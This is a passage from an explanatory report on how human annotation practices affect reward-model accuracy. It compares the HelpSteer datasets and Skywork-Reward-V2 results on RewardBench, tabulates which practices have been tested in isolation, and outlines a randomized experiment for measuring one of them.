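| Difficult chat | 59.7 | 80.3 |
| Safety | 56.8 | 92.8 |
| Reasoning | 54.9 | 90.7 |
| Older preference datasets (not part of the overall score) | 67.7 | 66.5 |

The first dataset did slightly better on ordinary chat and on older preference data. More accurate labels alone would probably have helped at least a little everywhere. Many other things changed between the two datasets:

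- Most prompts in the first came from business tasks such as summarizing long documents. Most in the second came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and 29% had several turns.
- The first used responses from a single model. The second used several generations of models and some human writers, and its responses were three times as long.
- Annotators rated two responses to each prompt one after the other, instead of four.
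- The second also had the larger team, clearer guidelines and filtering for disagreement described earlier.

The training settings may also have favored the newer data, because the researchers tuned the learning rate for their main models and reused the settings for the comparison. A reward model trained on OpenAssistant's data from the same base model scored 79.1 on RewardBench. This was 13 points higher than the model trained on the first HelpSteer dataset, even though OpenAssistant's volunteers had taken no test and HelpSteer's annotators were trained. RewardBench scores therefore depend on much more than how carefully the data was labeled.

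Skywork-Reward-V2 later trained smaller reward models on many public datasets, using only which response was better and ignoring the detailed ratings. The models scored 78.8 on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer and 83.7 when trained on HelpSteer2, a gap of about five points instead of 23. Averaged over seven tests, the scores were 61.7 and 63.6, and HelpSteer was ahead on two tests of factual or logical correctness. HelpSteer3 averaged 68.2, but it also had new prompts, responses and annotators. Based on these comparisons, the effect of using three annotators could be anywhere from nothing to a few points.

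### Why the findings differ

The type of error explains much of the conflict. Stiennon and colleagues had trained annotators who were usually right, so even a weak label added some information. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 data, many labels were backwards, and removing or reversing them helped. A developer can find out which case applies by having experts judge a sample of the labels that a filter would remove. It is probably better to keep those labels if about 70% of them are right, but the filter is useful if only 40% are.

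The effect of annotation errors also depends on the amount of data. Random errors can average out across similar comparisons, but a dataset of 2,000 has few of these. With millions of comparisons, most of the remaining damage should come from systematic errors, which could be why extra uncurated data helped so little. Another possible reason is that the additional comparisons covered nothing new. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 comparisons from a safety dataset gave better RewardBench results than 140,000 from Anthropic's, so relevance can matter more than quantity.

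Tests of reward models also differ in what they measure. RewardBench and similar tests mostly contain comparisons in which one response is clearly better, often because the other has an error. Reward models should do well on these tests if they are trained on labels from annotators who look up facts and run code. Such checking might help little when a reward model has to predict which of two correct answers people enjoy reading. AI models also helped to create many of the tests, so labels made with AI advice may match them partly because both contain the same mistakes.

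When a test is built from the same kind of labels as the training data, a reward model can raise its score by learning the annotators' biases. Among 39 public datasets in the Skywork-Reward-V2 results, two collections of Chatbot Arena votes gave the highest scores (69.4 and 67.1) on a test made from Chatbot Arena votes, but both were in the bottom quarter on RewardBench. The scores alone don't show whether the votes capture real preferences that RewardBench doesn't measure or habits such as favoring long, neatly formatted answers.

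Errors in the test labels also make real improvements look smaller. If test labels are 83% accurate and their errors are random, a reward model that improves by three points will appear to improve by only two. A developer deciding whether to pay for better labels therefore needs a test set that is labeled more accurately than the training data, and by different people.

### Which practices have been isolated

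Few experiments change one annotation practice, keep everything else the same and measure the reward model. The table covers the main practices:

| Practice | Evidence on trained models | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing low-confidence labels | Direct test on summaries | Worse |
| Removing annotators with low agreement | Direct test on summaries | No benefit |
| Training only on high-agreement comparisons | Direct test on summaries, with small datasets | Worse than a mixture |
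| Keeping comparisons with large estimated gaps | Direct test on chat data | Better win rates, similar accuracy |
| Giving annotators notes and tools | Partly isolated, on different comparisons | Clear gain for the full protocol |
| Training annotators to apply a rule | Randomized test with a simple driving game | Depended on the rule |
| Several labels instead of more comparisons | Direct test on language tasks with right answers | Slightly worse |
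| Qualification tests, hidden test items, feedback and adjudication | No clear test on preference data | Unknown |

The practices in the last row are among the most widely recommended. They may well work, since they can remove annotators who click at random and correct misunderstandings that would otherwise affect thousands of labels. But the evidence for them comes from agreement rates, other kinds of tasks, or projects that changed many things at once.

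A developer could test one of these practices without much extra work. To measure the effect of hidden test items, the developer would randomly divide new annotators into two groups, use the items to remove people from only one group, and have both groups label the same comparisons. The developer would then train several reward models on each set of labels, because results vary between training runs, and test them all on labels from a third group. With 2,000 test comparisons, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of about one percentage point, so the test could detect a gain as large as the full Skywork protocol's but would probably miss a half-point gain.
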